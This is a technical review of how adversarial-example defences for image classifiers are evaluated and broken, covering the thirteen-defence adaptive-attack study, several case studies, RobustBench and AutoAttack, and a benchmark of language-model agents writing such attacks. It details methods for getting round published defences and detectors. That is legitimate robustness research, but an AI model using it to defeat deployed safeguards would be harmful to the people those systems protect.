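Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector for a budget of ε can build a robust classifier for a budget of ε/2. This means robust detection is not much easier than robust classification, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

Here a robust detector labels the clean image correctly and, for every version within ε of it, either gives the correct label or rejects. Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

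1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of the image for a version that the detector accepts, and return the label of that version.

The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label. The classifier is therefore always right on that image.

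The second step makes the classifier too slow for anyone to run. With a budget of 8/255 for the detector, the number of CIFAR-10 images to search can have more than 2,900 digits. A quicker, approximate search would lose the guarantee, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good, fast detector. Tramèr argues that a good detector would still be a surprise, because the slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector does, and the evidence so far suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does.

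This gives a quick check on whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defence. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed, though none of their papers mentioned this.

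Passing the check is no evidence that a detector works. The Odds Are Odd was one of the two detectors that passed, with an implied accuracy of 66% compared with 79% for the best classifier, but Tramèr and three colleagues had already broken it completely.

### Thirteen defences and how they failed

That break was part of a 2020 study of adaptive attacks by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented all of them. Twelve were for images and one was a detector for speech recognition. In earlier surveys, few papers included an adaptive attack on their own defence. By 2020 nearly all did, although Tramèr and colleagues note that at least three of the thirteen had no proper adaptive test.

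A circumvented defence may still have some robust accuracy. One kept 37% instead of the reported 55%. Another, which mixes each image with other pictures before classifying it, fell from roughly 57% to 43.9%, close to its classifier's 42.5% without the mixing. The researchers offered their attacks to the defences' developers, and those behind twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results.

The attacks needed no new techniques. In many of the original tests, researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without checking whether it suited the new one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore described their whole process, including the attempts that failed.

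They began by reading the paper and the code for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable. Odd results are useful clues. One defence combined many small classifiers through an error-correcting code, and its paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture plain grey, so the original attack must have been failing. It failed because the code took logarithms and exponentials of the same numbers several times, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary steps and making a few standard improvements to the attack cut accuracy at 0.031 (about 8/255) from the reported 57% to under 5%.

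Next, the researchers looked for the part of the defence that its robustness depended on. Complicated defences often have only one or two parts that matter. For example, one "generative" classifier scored each class by adding up four quantities, using several networks and a lot of randomness. They found that only one of the four differed much between classes. Attacking that quantity reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, before they had tried to fool the detector that came with the classifier.

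The attack also needs a consistent loss, which Tramèr and colleagues define as one where a higher value always means a stronger attack. One defence had a separate detector for each class and accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted class accepted it. The attack in the defence's original paper tried to raise the score of whichever wrong class's detector was already highest, even if the classifier had predicted a different class. The new attack chose one wrong class, made the classifier predict it, and then raised only that class's detector score. When this was repeated for every wrong class, robust accuracy was 11%, compared with 30% under the original attack.

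A simple attack is often stronger than an elaborate one, and it is easier to see why it fails. One detector accepted an image only if random noise left its label unchanged and a short attack could change it. Its developers had tested it with an attack whose loss had four terms, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial image that the classifier labelled with very high confidence, then used a binary search between that image and the original to look for one that passed both tests. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

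Finally, they checked whether a stronger search would change the result. For the defence with one detector per class, doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. The defence was also simple and had no obvious source of gradient masking, so they thought a much better attack was unlikely.

The researchers did not always follow their own advice to use a consistent loss. One defence took a majority vote of three networks, and they attacked the average of the three sets of probabilities. That loss isn't consistent, because two networks can outvote a third however confident it is. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better loss.

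### Case 1: k-Winners-Take-All

This defence masks its gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the largest outputs (the top tenth in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps instead of changing smoothly. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the paper reported 13.1% robust accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

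The original tests used gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, but no attacks that query the model directly. Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck.

They then plotted the loss along a random line from an image and found flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, even for changes of less than 0.1%. A gradient gives only the slope of one flat stretch, so it can't show where the next jump leads. But a loss with many small jumps can still have an overall slope. To find it, the researchers averaged over 20,000 random perturbations around the current image at every step of the attack. With 100 steps, this takes about two million evaluations per image.

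The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained model's fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone keeps about 45% in other tests, so the defence had removed the benefit of adversarial training. Like thermometer encoding, it had presumably weakened the attack used in training. The study found a milder case in ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%.

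### Case 2: The Odds Are Odd

This detector adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Its developers assumed that noise would disturb an adversarial image more than a clean one. For a predicted class $y$ and another class $i$, the detector calculates

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[z_i(x+\eta)-z_y(x+\eta)\right]}_{\text{lead of } i \text{ under noise}} + \underbrace{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}_{\text{lead of } y \text{ without noise}} ,$$

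where η is the noise. It rejects the image if the total is too high for any class. In other words, it measures how much of the predicted class's lead disappears when noise is added. The reported detection rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 71.4%.

Suppose the predicted class of a clean image leads by 5 without noise and by 4 with it, a drop of 1. PGD pushes the loss as high as it can, which makes the classifier too confident, so its image might have a lead of 30 without noise and 10 with it, a drop of 20. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1. Noise easily pushes that image back across, so the class predicted without noise now trails by 6, a drop of 6.1. The detector catches both attacks because their drops are much larger than the clean image's.

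The original adaptive test had combined PGD with an average over the noise. This makes the image less fragile, but PGD still makes it too confident. Tramèr and colleagues wanted an image with perfectly ordinary logits, so they copied some. They took a clean image $x_t$ of another class and minimised

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

The classifier always gave the wrong label, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version that used ten kinds of noise, and needed more computation, caught 10%. When the researchers also averaged this new loss over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero, below the detector's rejection rate for clean images, leaving the defence with no robust accuracy.

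The averaging failed in the original test but worked here because the loss had changed. The same method may not work on an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are much harder to match to those of another class. Tramèr and colleagues left that case as an open question.

### Case 3: an ensemble trained to disagree

An ensemble combines the answers of several networks. The Ensemble Diversity defence trains its networks to agree on the right class but spread the remaining probability differently over the wrong classes, in the hope that no small change will fool them all. Its paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, which allows each pixel value to change by up to about 2.6 on a 0–255 scale.

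Nothing in this design should mask gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected the attack settings. According to the paper, the ensemble was also more robust than an adversarially trained model at a budget of 0.02 (30.4% against 27.8%), which seemed unlikely. The original tests included many attacks, but several were close relatives of PGD and ran for only ten steps. Each step was a tenth of the budget, so a pixel needed all ten steps in the same direction to get from its original value to the limit.

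| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack (BB) on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of BB | 0% |

Like the Boundary Attack, BB starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original. This suited the few images on which PGD kept failing. Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so a researcher who had only increased the number of steps would have stopped at 10%.

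Fitting the attack to this defence mostly required better settings. It didn't require a special loss or an understanding of the theory behind the defence. Any of the first few changes would have shown that the reported figure was wrong.

### A spare class that catches attacks

A recent type of defence exploits the usual definition of a successful attack. It adds $K$ "dummy" classes to a classifier with $K$ classes, one for each real class. The classifier is trained to label clean images of cats "cat" and adversarial images of cats "dummy cat". In use, it reports "cat" for both.

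*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, March 2026) showed why ordinary attacks do badly here. They try to raise any other logit above the true one, and the spare is the easiest to raise. The table gives logits for an invented picture of a cat, leaving out the spare dog and spare fox because their logits stay low throughout.

| | Cat | Spare cat | Dog | Fox | Reported label |
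|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | cat |
| After an ordinary attack | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | cat |
| After an attack on both cat classes | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | dog |

By the ordinary margin, the second image is a clear success, because the best other logit beats "cat" by 5 − 2 = 3. But the defence turns "spare cat" back into "cat". A real success needs

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i ,$$

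where $y+K$ is the spare for class $y$. In the second row, the left side is 5 and the right side is 3, so the attack has failed. In the third row they are 2.5 and 3, so it has succeeded, although its ordinary margin is only 1.

DAWA therefore attacks both classes in the pair. Its loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}} .$$

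Here $\tilde z$ is the list of logits divided by the gap between the top two, which stops the gradient from vanishing when the model is very confident. The weight α makes the attack focus on lowering whichever class in the pair has the higher logit. In the example with $c = 2$, α is 0.998 for the clean image, so the attack focuses almost entirely on lowering "cat". For the second image α is 0.002, so it focuses on "spare cat" instead. For the third α is 0.27, so it lowers both. A very large $c$ would make α jump between 0 and 1, which Yu and colleagues found made the attack weaker.

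The table shows CIFAR-10 results at ℓ∞ 8/255 for three models that combine DUCAT, a dummy-class method, with different kinds of adversarial training. The last column is for a version of DAWA that also runs targeted attacks.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
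| Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

The exact figures are a little uncertain, because a chart in the same paper gives the PGD-trained model 35.60% and 26.42% under the two versions of DAWA. The overestimate is more than 20 points either way. DUCAT's developers had presented it as a way to avoid the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. These results suggest that the trade-off remains, because the two models with the best clean accuracy have the lowest robust accuracy, well below the figure of about 45% for Mądry and colleagues' method.

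DAWA may be more elaborate than necessary. A simpler test is to merge each pair into a single class, using the larger of the two logits, and run AutoAttack on the result. The merged classifier is the function the defence computes, so attacking it is the first thing to try under Tramèr and colleagues' advice to attack the whole defence. Comparing DAWA with this test would show how much of the improvement comes from the new loss.

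### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that stacks noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and passes them through one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers each produce a set of logits, which are combined by a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest logit, then each class's highest remaining value across the layers, and then takes the third-highest value for each class, so that no single layer can decide the label.

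When an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation pushed a blank image towards "cat", something like a cat appeared. This was unusually persuasive evidence for the defence, because robust models often have this property and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested whether the original attack was reliable. They replaced the network's last layer and retrained it so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A reliable attack should then succeed on nearly every image, but the original succeeded on only 60%. A plot of the loss also showed sharp spikes, caused mostly by the defence's random noise.

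They then made adversarial images on a copy of the model that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, and tested them on the real defence. The rest of the attack was standard improvements. The table gives accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, and the fourth to sixth rows each add to the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
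| Images made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Margin loss, more steps and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a version of Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The biggest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax. Images made without it still worked well on the full defence, so CrossMax had been hiding the model's weakness rather than making it more robust. The tests used only 100 images, so the final figures could easily be off by several points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported somewhat better results for larger models, some with adversarial training, but had not released those models for others to attack.

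The attackers also made a mistake in the first version of their attack, which ran in several stages. Each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the final perturbations could be ten times larger than allowed. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues published corrected results. They now save the finished images to disk and use a separate program to check the budget and run the original defence on them.

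### Learning to Verify

The detector in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) is a good test of how far adaptive evaluation has come. It leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the label the classifier chose. The thresholds are set to reject about 5% of clean images.

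The verifier learns to give the original labels to images that fool the classifier and also raise the verifier's loss. A further term makes the hidden layers respond to each attack image as they would to a clean picture of the target class. The paper calls these typical responses "signatures".

In the tests, the attacker knows both networks and attacks them together. The table shows how often the detector accepted an image that had fooled the classifier. The first three attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the fourth had an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. The last column gives the best result among four older detectors, each under a PGD attack on its own score. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has larger images.

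| Dataset | PGD | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack, then PGD | ℓ2 attack | Best older detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7% |

This is a much better evaluation than those of 2017. The attacks target the detector's actual score, and the paper openly reports the detector's failures under ℓ2. That ℓ2 budget is severe for CIFAR-10. It is six times the usual one and allows a typical change of about 14 steps out of 255 per value. On STL-10, whose pictures are normally 96 by 96 pixels, the same budget allows only about 5 steps, which may be why the detector did better there.

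The attacks in the first three columns all follow gradients of the same two networks, and the third finishes with the same kind of PGD as the first. Their similar results therefore may not show that the verifier has learned something common to different ℓ∞ attacks, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest. Tramèr and colleagues had criticised the diverse ensemble's tests for using closely related attacks, which tend to fail together. A long query attack, or Bryniarski and colleagues' method for conflicting gradients, would be a more independent check.

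The attacks were also targeted, with the wrong label chosen in advance. A real attacker would usually accept any wrong label and could try all nine on CIFAR-10, keeping whichever got past the verifier. The 57% is therefore probably well below what a determined attacker could achieve.

Even if the reported result is accurate, it is modest. If 57% of successful attacks get through, the system resists roughly 43% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training alone gives about the same robust accuracy against untargeted attacks, without the option of rejecting an image. The verifier's advantage is that the original classifier keeps its 93% clean accuracy, although the system rejects one clean image in twenty.

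The paper's own comparisons also show that the protection comes from adversarial training of a second network, the verifier, a method that *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) had already applied to detectors. Without training against attacks on itself, the verifier let through 99.8% of the adversarial images in a CIFAR-10 test, compared with 53.8% for the full version. Removing the signatures improved detection, reducing the share let through under PGD from 57.2% to 51.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images.

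## How much of a defence evaluation can be standardised or automated?

Writing a new attack for every defence is slow, and researchers disagree about how often it is necessary. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the thirteen defences they studied that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. The RobustBench paper argues that a benchmark can estimate robustness accurately "mostly without adaptive attacks", as long as it restricts which models may enter.

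These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Tramèr and colleagues were considering any possible defence, while RobustBench's claim covers only the models it admits. Whether that claim holds depends largely on how often the standard test gives wrong results for those models.

A benchmark that relies only on adaptive attacks needs enough people to carry them out. An earlier website, RobustML, collected robustness claims and depended on outsiders to test them. According to Croce and colleagues, who built RobustBench, too few outsiders did, so the site no longer gives a full picture of the field.

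### Four attacks and one worst case

RobustBench's standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to work without tuning. It runs four attacks in order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

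The second and third attacks try all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 and nine of the 999 on ImageNet. An image that survives the whole sequence has withstood 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

The targeted loss needed a small repair. With $t$ for the target class, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)} .$$

The ordinary DLR loss divides by $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$. Suppose the logits are 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog", 1 for "fox" and 0 for "horse", and the attacker wants "fox". Dividing by that difference would give −(4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = −1, and the loss would stay at −1 for as long as "fox" was in third place, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. Replacing $z_{(3)}$ with the average of the third and fourth logits gives −3/3.5, or about −0.86, and this value changes as the "fox" logit rises.

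Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The final score is therefore a worst case for each image separately. If $s_{a,i}$ is 1 when the model classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a s_{a,i} .$$

Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and two attacks each break 40 of them. If 25 of the broken images are common to both attacks, the attacks together break 55, and robust accuracy is 45%. Averaging the two results would give 60%, which overstates robustness because an attacker can try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, reported averages, and Carlini criticised it for this.

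A second attack adds most to an evaluation when it fails on different images from the first. AutoAttack therefore includes FAB and Square Attack, which work quite differently from Auto-PGD.

The tutorial that Croce and colleagues supply with their software shows the sequence on a small scale, using 50 CIFAR-10 images. An adversarially trained model classifies 46 of them correctly before any attack. Ordinary PGD reduces its accuracy to 58%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of the 46, which leaves 54%, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss breaks one more, leaving 52%. The leaderboard lists 59.53% for the same model, so 50 images are far too few to measure its robustness, though they are enough to compare attacks roughly.

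### What the first large re-test found

Croce and Hein thought bad evaluations persisted because attacks had to be tuned for each defence. Even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines sometimes got the tests wrong. So Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 recent papers.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. AutoAttack+, a version that needs slightly more computation, reduced the exceptions to one. For thirteen models, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the reported figure. No one had studied those models individually or written new code for them, which is strong evidence that many published errors were ordinary ones that a competent fixed test would have caught.

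RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard still lists four published defences that have robust accuracy of 1.35% or less under AutoAttack alone, and clean accuracy of 89% to 94%.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as a definitive one. But many later papers have treated models that survive it as robust, which is a much stronger claim.

### Who may enter

RobustBench tries to make the stronger claim roughly true by limiting the models it accepts. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds:

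- **Models whose gradients are generally zero.** An example is a model that rounds its input. An attacker would need either query attacks, which are weaker than gradient attacks, or a method such as BPDA, which the researchers say is hard to standardise because someone has to choose the stand-in.
- **Models that make random choices when they classify.** Averaging over the randomness often works but isn't always enough. The same image can also get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
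- **Models that run an optimisation loop on each new image.** Calculating a gradient through the loop is difficult or extremely expensive, and attackers usually need losses made by hand.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They make an exception for methods with a mathematical guarantee. They admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and promise to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

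RobustBench's rules exclude DiffPure because it adds random noise, Defense-GAN because it runs an optimisation loop, and thermometer encoding because it removes the gradient. Detectors that reject images don't fit the format either. RobustBench therefore avoids most of the cases in which Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues found the worst errors. These restrictions are a reasonable way to keep a leaderboard reliable, but they mean the results aren't evidence that adaptive attacks are mostly unnecessary for defences in general.

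The rules also don't keep out every problem. The dummy-class models that Yu and colleagues broke seem to satisfy all three rules, yet AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of two of them by more than 20 points. RobustBench might have exposed that fault by accident, because it expects one score for each real class, so a developer would have had to merge each real class with its dummy class before submitting the model.

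New entries also need a public paper, and the developers must give RobustBench the model's weights, though they needn't publish them. RobustBench then runs AutoAttack itself. It can list a model temporarily based on the developers' own AutoAttack results, but marks the entry as unverified.

### The state of the leaderboard

One advantage of a fixed test is that old and new models take the same one. These are the CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ 8/255 that set a new record for best-known robust accuracy, taking the highest entry from each year:

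| Year | Main ingredients | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | The same, with better data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images and a redesigned network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
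| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' model, which still ranked first in spring 2026. None of the 98 defended models on the list was newer than 2024, which could mean that progress has slowed or that fewer people now submit models. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the best models score just under 60%.

Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of this progress. In 2021 Croce and colleagues noted that the leading entries were still variants of it, with additions such as extra data and averaged weights. This helps explain why the standard test works as well as it does. Most entries are ordinary networks that differ only in how they were trained, and gradient attacks generally work on such networks.

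Attacks on Mądry and colleagues' model seem close to their limit. By 2021 the best and second-best published attacks differed by only 0.03 points, and the second and third by 0.04. Croce and colleagues also warned that so many researchers had tested new attacks on that one model that some of the attacks might have become overfitted to it.

A high rank on the list is also weak evidence of how well a model handles changes outside the budget. In the software's tutorial, an undefended model correctly classifies 74.4% of 1,000 very foggy CIFAR-10 pictures, while three adversarially trained models score between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable example, because adversarial training helps on average across the types of image damage in that collection.

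### Warnings and outside results

AutoAttack includes a simple check on its own results. Square Attack uses no gradients and runs last, so it should find almost no new adversarial examples if the gradient attacks have worked. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, the program displays a warning that the result may be unreliable.

The rule came from k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. It satisfies the admission rules, and the leaderboard model's accuracy under attack was 52.4% in the original paper. AutoAttack cut this to 18.50%, with more than 10 points of the drop due to Square Attack alone. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack 30 times per image instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. The true figure may be lower still, because the attack that Tramèr and colleagues wrote for this defence left a different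 model using it with 0.16% accuracy.

The standard test correctly identified the defence as weak but mismeasured how weak it was. This error hardly matters to someone choosing a model, since nobody would want one at either 18.50% or 7.40%. It would matter much more near the top of the table, where methods are only a point or two apart.

Anyone with a better attack can report it through a form in the project's code repository. The leaderboard has one column for AutoAttack's result and another for the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found, and it ranks models by the second. The two columns differ for 16 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models. In 12 of those cases the difference is less than 0.4 points, and in most it is below 0.1. These are the four large corrections:

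| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | What found the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Mainly repeated runs of Square Attack |
| SODEF | 71.28% | 64.20% | Images made on the model it is built on |
| MeanSparse, on the 2023 record model | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record model | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |

All four models have something unusual inside the network. SODEF, the stabilised network that did badly in the re-test of test-time defences, adds a block that solves a differential equation. Scores have hardly changed for the models that differ from an ordinary network only in their training. This fits RobustBench's claim fairly well but doesn't prove it, since the two columns may agree for many of the other 82 models only because nobody has tried an attack besides AutoAttack.

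### MeanSparse: a record that disappeared

MeanSparse is the most interesting of the four because it briefly appeared to be the most robust CIFAR-10 model. The 75.28% that Bunzel's survey gave for the best model on the leaderboard came from MeanSparse.

The defence adds an operation after the activation functions of a network that has already been adversarially trained. The operation compares each internal value with that value's average over many images. If the two are close, it replaces the value with the average. Otherwise, it leaves the value unchanged. The idea is that these small variations carry little useful information, but an attacker can exploit them.

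Suppose the average is 2.0 and the operation replaces any value within 0.3 of it with the average. Values of 1.9 and 2.2 both become 2.0, while 2.4 stays at 2.4. Between 1.7 and 2.3 the output is constant, so the gradient through that value is zero. Rounding pixels causes the same problem, but here it occurs inside the network and only in some places. The model as a whole still has gradients, so it satisfies RobustBench's first rule.

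According to RobustBench's note on the entry, the lower figure of 73.10% "is due to APGD (both versions) with BPDA". The note doesn't describe the stand-in, but the natural choice is the identity function, which lets the gradient pass through the flat parts.

RobustBench's separate list for CIFAR-100 shows the same thing. In each case, the second column gives the best-known accuracy of the model to which the developers added MeanSparse.

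| Base model | Base alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 record | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 record | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse improved all three models by one to two points. With BPDA, all three did slightly worse than they did without MeanSparse. The smallest deficit, 0.41 points, is too small to conclude much from, but no model showed a benefit with BPDA.

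SODEF follows the same pattern. The model it is built on has 66.56% robust accuracy. SODEF appeared to raise this by almost five points, but turned out to lower it by more than two.

RobustBench flags k-Winners-Take-All and SODEF as cases where AutoAttack may be unreliable, but not MeanSparse. It flags a defence only when Square Attack finds more adversarial examples than the gradient attacks. On a model with strong adversarial training, a working gradient attack usually finds more than Square Attack, so a partly blocked one may still do at least as well and raise no flag. The check is therefore good at detecting gradients that have failed badly, but it can easily miss an error of two points in robust accuracy. An error of that size at the top of this leaderboard can make a defence appear to set a record when it is worse than the previous best.

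None of this needed much ingenuity, since BPDA dates from 2018 and crafting adversarial images on the base model is older. Both could be part of a routine check for any defence that adds a component to an existing model. The evaluator would first attack the whole system with the component replaced by the identity on the backward pass, then attack the model without the component and test the resulting images on the whole system. Tramèr and colleagues meant that a person still has to notice which component to replace when they said that attacks need fitting to the defence, although this fitting takes only minutes for a defence like MeanSparse.

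### Can a program do the fitting?

A program can automate some of the choices by searching. Scionis and colleagues' program assembled combinations of existing attacks, and the search could also include different losses and backward-pass stand-ins. But such a program can only combine the parts people give it. It wouldn't have found, for example, that one of the thirteen defences accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted class accepted it.

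Language models can read a defence's code and write an attack for it, which is closer to what a researcher does. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on the benchmark, were among those who said in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. That claim was about a fixed procedure, so it is compatible with using an agent that can write a different attack each time.

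To collect the defences, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers, almost everything uploaded to a large preprint server in ten years. A simple text classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. GPT-4o reduced these to 1,652 that might describe defences. The researchers dropped papers that didn't link to any code and read the rest, which left 211 that definitely described defences and were reasonably different from one another. They kept only a few versions of adversarial training, because an attack on one would generally work on the others.

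Then they tried to run the code. Most of it still didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because it depended on obsolete software or lacked instructions. This left 46 papers and 51 working implementations. For comparison, they added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, in which the teachers had rewritten published defences to be as short and clear as possible.

For each defence, the agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return 1,000 altered images within the budget. It can also have the paper, though this didn't help in early tests and sometimes made its results worse. There is no limit on time or attempts. The researchers count a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy.

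| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The main finding is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises but less than half as well on the real code, so success on exercises like these does not reliably predict success on real code.

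Much of the difficulty had nothing to do with adversarial examples. The agent worked through four stages, and the researchers recorded how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet got with the 51 real defences:

| Stage | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Make the whole calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack (FGSM) | 13 |
| Carry out a successful many-step attack (PGD) | 11 |

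The agent failed on 40 defences, and for half of them it never got the model running in the required form. None of the models tested at that stage broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. The later failures look more like those of human researchers. In one case, the agent replaced a difficult step with an invented gradient that added up the pixel values, and it never found a way round gradients that pointed in useless directions. Deciding whether a middle stage had succeeded took some judgement, so those counts are less certain than the final one.

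The definition of a break makes the percentages hard to interpret. Mądry and colleagues' model has 87.14% clean accuracy on RobustBench, and half of that is 43.57%. Its best-known robust accuracy is 44.04%, so by this rule no known attack breaks it. A benchmark that includes adversarially trained models probably can't be solved completely, so an agent that breaks 37% of all 51 defences has probably broken a larger share of the breakable ones. The rule also gives full credit for reducing a defence's robust accuracy to 40%, even if a human expert could have reduced it to zero. It therefore measures whether an agent can find a serious weakness better than it measures whether the agent could replace an expert.

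Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, so the agents might have remembered those attacks. Carlini and colleagues think this made little difference, because giving an agent the paper describing the attack hardly improved its results.

The published scores are for models from mid-2025 or earlier. The share of real defences that the best single agent broke rose from 21% to 30% between the March and July versions of the paper. Most of these attempts failed at programming, and language models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so 37% is very probably too low for current models.

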